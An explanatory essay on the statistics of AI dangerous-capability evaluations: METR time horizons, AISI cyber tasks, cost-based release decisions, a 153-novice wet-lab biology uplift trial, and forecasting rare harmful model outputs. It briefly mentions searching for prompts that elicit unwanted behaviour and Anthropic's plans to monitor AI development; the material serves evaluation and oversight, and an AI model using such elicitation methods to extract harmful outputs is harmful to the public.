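METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A weakness of the method is its small number of long tasks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

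The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, a difference of about three and a half doublings. METR (2026) estimated from its enlarged set of tasks that horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the interval for one model covers about 15 months of progress. The trend is more certain than any one model's position on it because it combines many models, but it also depends on the tasks. METR's earlier set gave a doubling time of 165 days.

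The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about AI timelines and national competition from just 14 samples. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. A few more long tasks that happened to suit the model could have raised the estimate considerably.

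Estimates become less certain as AI models improve, because fewer of the test tasks are hard enough for them to fail. In May 2026 METR began warning that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Some of the uncertainty also comes from the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable statistical models, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models, while often raising the 80% horizons.

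AISI has the same difficulty with its own 80% time horizons for cyber tasks. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the usual token limit. A model that can solve 80% of such long tasks would have a 26% chance of being able to solve all six, so a perfect score doesn't show that the true share is above 80%. The one-sided lower limit on that share is 61%, and running the same six tasks again wouldn't raise it. A hierarchical statistical model could use some information from shorter tasks, but measuring these models' limits requires more long tasks, including some that they fail.

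## How should evaluators decide when the trials do not settle the matter?

Developers often have to decide how to release a model before the test results are clear. If a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber exercise, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Yet the developer may have only weeks to choose between releasing the model freely and restricting it, for example by blocking some requests or admitting only approved users. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how bad each possible mistake would be.

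### Weighing the two mistakes

The developer can release a dangerous model or needlessly restrict a safe one. Let *P* be the probability that the model is dangerous, and let *L* be the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second. Measured in needless restrictions, releasing the model has an expected cost of *PL*, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *P*. Restricting is therefore better when

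$$P > \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 20% of attempts and a safe one never would. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance the model is dangerous. The model then fails all ten attempts. A dangerous model would do that 10.7% of the time, so the probability of danger falls from 30% to 4.4%.

Two developers could get this result and rightly make opposite decisions. The first runs the model only on its own servers and can tighten the safeguards later, so it considers releasing a dangerous model ten times as bad as a needless restriction. It should restrict the model only if *P* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%, so it releases the model. The second plans to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once other people have copied them. If it considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times as bad as a needless restriction, its threshold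 is 1/101, or about 1%, and it should hold the model back.

The evaluator's starting point matters as much as the costs:

| Probability of danger before the test | After ten failures | Decision if *L* is 10 | Decision if *L* is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Release | Release |
| 30% | 4.4% | Release | Restrict |
| 70% | 20% | Restrict | Restrict |

The second developer can also keep testing. Suppose it runs twenty more attempts and releases the model only if they all fail. A dangerous model would pass this extra test about 1.2% of the time, so the expected loss drops from 0.96 needless restrictions to 0.05. The extra attempts are worth running if the loss from their expense and delay is less than about nine-tenths of a needless restriction.

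Kaur uses the same reasoning to calculate how many prompts a safety benchmark needs. Suppose a regulator sets *L* at 100 and initially thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. The regulator should accept a clean result only if the test has at least 915 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the test needs at least 9,204.

### Who has to provide the evidence

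Few developers state *L* or *P* openly. By default, they usually either restrict a model unless tests rule out the danger or restrict it only once tests have shown the danger. As in the court cases about poker and fantasy sports, whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose when the evidence is weak.

Suppose a success rate of 10% would be dangerous and the test has ten attempts. Ruling that rate out with 95% confidence takes 29 straight failures. A developer who restricts models unless danger is ruled out will therefore restrict every model, which makes the test pointless. A developer who restricts only on proof of danger, counting a single success as proof, will release a model with a true rate of 10% about 35% of the time.

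The best reason for requiring developers to rule out danger is that they control the tests. A developer whose model can be released unless someone shows that it is dangerous benefits from a short test with poor prompts, but one who has to show that the model is safe has a reason to test thoroughly. The requirement also suits cases where the harm could not be undone.

On the other hand, no number of failures can rule out a sufficiently rare success, so a strict version of this rule could restrict useful models forever. Biologists and security teams would lose tools they could use for defence. One developer's restraint may also achieve little if its rivals don't follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this reason for separating what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a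 "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it says Anthropic can't commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a decision can be reversed. In an article on testing biological risks, METR (2026) argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can strengthen the safeguards after release. That argument fails if the weights are published, or if too much harm could occur before the next study. METR also recommends building safeguards before a study shows that they are needed, because they can take months to develop. This seems right even for a developer who wants proof before restricting anything, since preparing a safeguard does not restrict users.

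### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some dangers depend on how much a model improves what people can do. Evaluators call this improvement "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Much of the noise comes from differences between the people. Running the model more often doesn't reduce this noise, because each participant is only one independent observation, however many weeks they spend in the laboratory. Evaluators also can't repeat the trial with the groups swapped, the way duplicate poker replays the same cards with the seats swapped, because someone who has learnt a technique is no longer a novice.

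*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

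The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

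The result is more informative in percentage points. A Wilson interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. METR's article gives a 15-point increase as an example of the larger effect that a future trial might find. This trial rules out an effect that large for these models, participants and time limits, but it doesn't rule out a 5-point increase, which would mean 50 more successes if a thousand people tried.

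The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size rule, an 80% chance would have required about 400 people per group.

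There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (one-sided P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the P value was 0.025. Hong and colleagues' conclusion that AI improved performance on this task is a little too strong, because they tested several tasks in two sets of participants, and one P value of 0.025 could easily be luck.

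The effect was much clearer on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose 4.16-fold, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can supply correct answers but growing cells also takes practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

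According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on trials, including one Anthropic published in 2025, had at most ten participants or were short. With five people in each group and no successes in one, the other would need at least four successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

### What the trial changed

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results beforehand. Some were experts in biosecurity and virology, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters also estimated the risk that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered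 their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change compared with the disagreement between forecasters. Before the trial, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, though it narrowed considerably after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Two people near opposite ends of that initial range could accept all the trial's results and still want opposite policies.

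Trials like this can still be worth their cost. The forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If an outbreak costs $1 trillion, that increase of 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year in expected damage. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and even a 1% chance of revealing such an increase in time to prevent it would be worth $40 million.

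The trial may also have underestimated what determined people could do. METR's article notes that the trial measured participants' ability to use the models as well as the models themselves. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them work out what was going wrong. However, participants who used the models more didn't do better, so more practice might not have helped. The trial also provides little direct evidence about teams of experts, who would be harder to recruit and whose success would be harder to define. And during the eight weeks it took, developers released four new leading models.

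### Getting more from a few trials

When complete successes are rare, an evaluator can score the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because people must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that is ahead early is likely to stay ahead. Their statistical model accounts for the order of the steps and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

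Step scores predict final success only if the later steps require the same abilities as the earlier ones. The exception among the 22 steps was completing the DNA task, the step that matters most. The AI group started this task sooner, but the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. An evaluator who looked only at the early steps would have predicted an advantage that disappeared by the end.

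Another problem with step scores is that few attempts reach the last steps. An expert can complete a difficult step so that the evaluator can test the rest. Suppose a task has five stages and a model passes each one 40% of the time. Only 1% of complete attempts will succeed, and ten attempts will probably reveal nothing about the final stage. If an expert prepares the starting point for each stage, the evaluator can make ten attempts at every stage. Four successes out of ten at each would give an estimate of

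$$0.4^5 \approx 1\%,$$

with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2% to 6%. That takes fifty short attempts, whereas about 300 complete ones would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

This estimate assumes that the model would reach each stage in as good a position as the expert leaves it. If the model would instead arrive with hidden mistakes or little time left, multiplying the stages' success rates will give too high an estimate. Active Site's trial similarly gave everyone the DNA they needed for the virus task. This let participants attempt the task even if they had failed to assemble DNA themselves, but they never had to carry their own work through from start to finish. In cyber tests, an expert could take a model past the office network where it got stuck in Cooling Tower and see whether it can attack the industrial equipment.

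For short answers, evaluators can calculate the probability of a dangerous response by multiplying the model's probabilities for each fragment of its text. This works even for a response that the model would produce only once in a billion tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by calculating the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query, then using the highest values to predict the highest probability among the far larger number of queries that real users will send.

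The prediction uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. On a suitable log-log plot, the highest probabilities lie close to a straight line, and the evaluator extends that line. In this invented example, the evaluator has tested a few thousand queries and can measure only the first two rows:

| One query in | Has a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002% |
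| 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 million | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the negative logarithm of the probability, from 20 to 10, 5, 2.5 and then 1.25. The test is unlikely to produce the dangerous answer, but about one in a million user queries should produce it at least 29% of the time.

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. If each halving there took a hundred times as many queries instead of ten, a query that bad would be one in a billion. Jones and colleagues say that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on the plot, but a short distance on a logarithmic scale can be a thousandfold increase in queries. The test queries must also resemble those users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts after release, using real queries. They also mention searching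 for prompts that bring out the behaviour, which is a useful check because it relies on different assumptions.

Pooling related tasks is the last way to get more from the same data. Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate is 1.32, although the raw ratio for completing all three was 0.79.

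Pooling can mislead if AI helps with some tasks and not others. The cell-growing task probably has a large influence on the pooled estimate, because it had 95 successes, while only nine people completed all three core tasks. A model that gives good instructions for growing cells but wrong DNA sequences may have no single typical effect across tasks. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so a new trial should test it before anyone relies on it.

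### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic's policy doesn't require statistical proof before the company treats a model as risky. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Acceleration counts as dramatic if the company observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, provided that the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress if it continues.

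On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements can both be true because the investor statement was about the company's expected progress rather than that one model.

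The evidence was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

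METR's later estimate was no more decisive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated roughly a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, but at face value, the estimate implies about an even chance that the true factor is above two. Waiting for more data is a problem here because the research that caused a trend is already finished by the time the trend is clear.

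Under the cost rule, even odds justify acting whenever a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm. Anthropic's planned response is also much less burdensome than stopping work. It includes keeping central records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and starting ambitious security projects. Once the threshold is crossed, an outside organisation must also review any risk report on such models if the public version leaves out important information.

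The policy sets a low standard of proof for extra monitoring and a much higher one for delaying a model. If Anthropic is ahead, it promises to wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a similar model. These standards are consistent if Anthropic believes that a needless delay would do far more harm than needless monitoring, but the standard for delay depends on what its rivals are doing as well as on how dangerous its own model is.

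Acting on expectations also makes a decision harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations anyway. Published evidence can also be too weak to support a conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because it relied on a small survey with poorly framed questions.

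Anthropic could preregister its forecasts with an outside reviewer, who could later publish how accurate the forecasts were without revealing technical details. This would show whether they are reliable enough to guide decisions about when to act.
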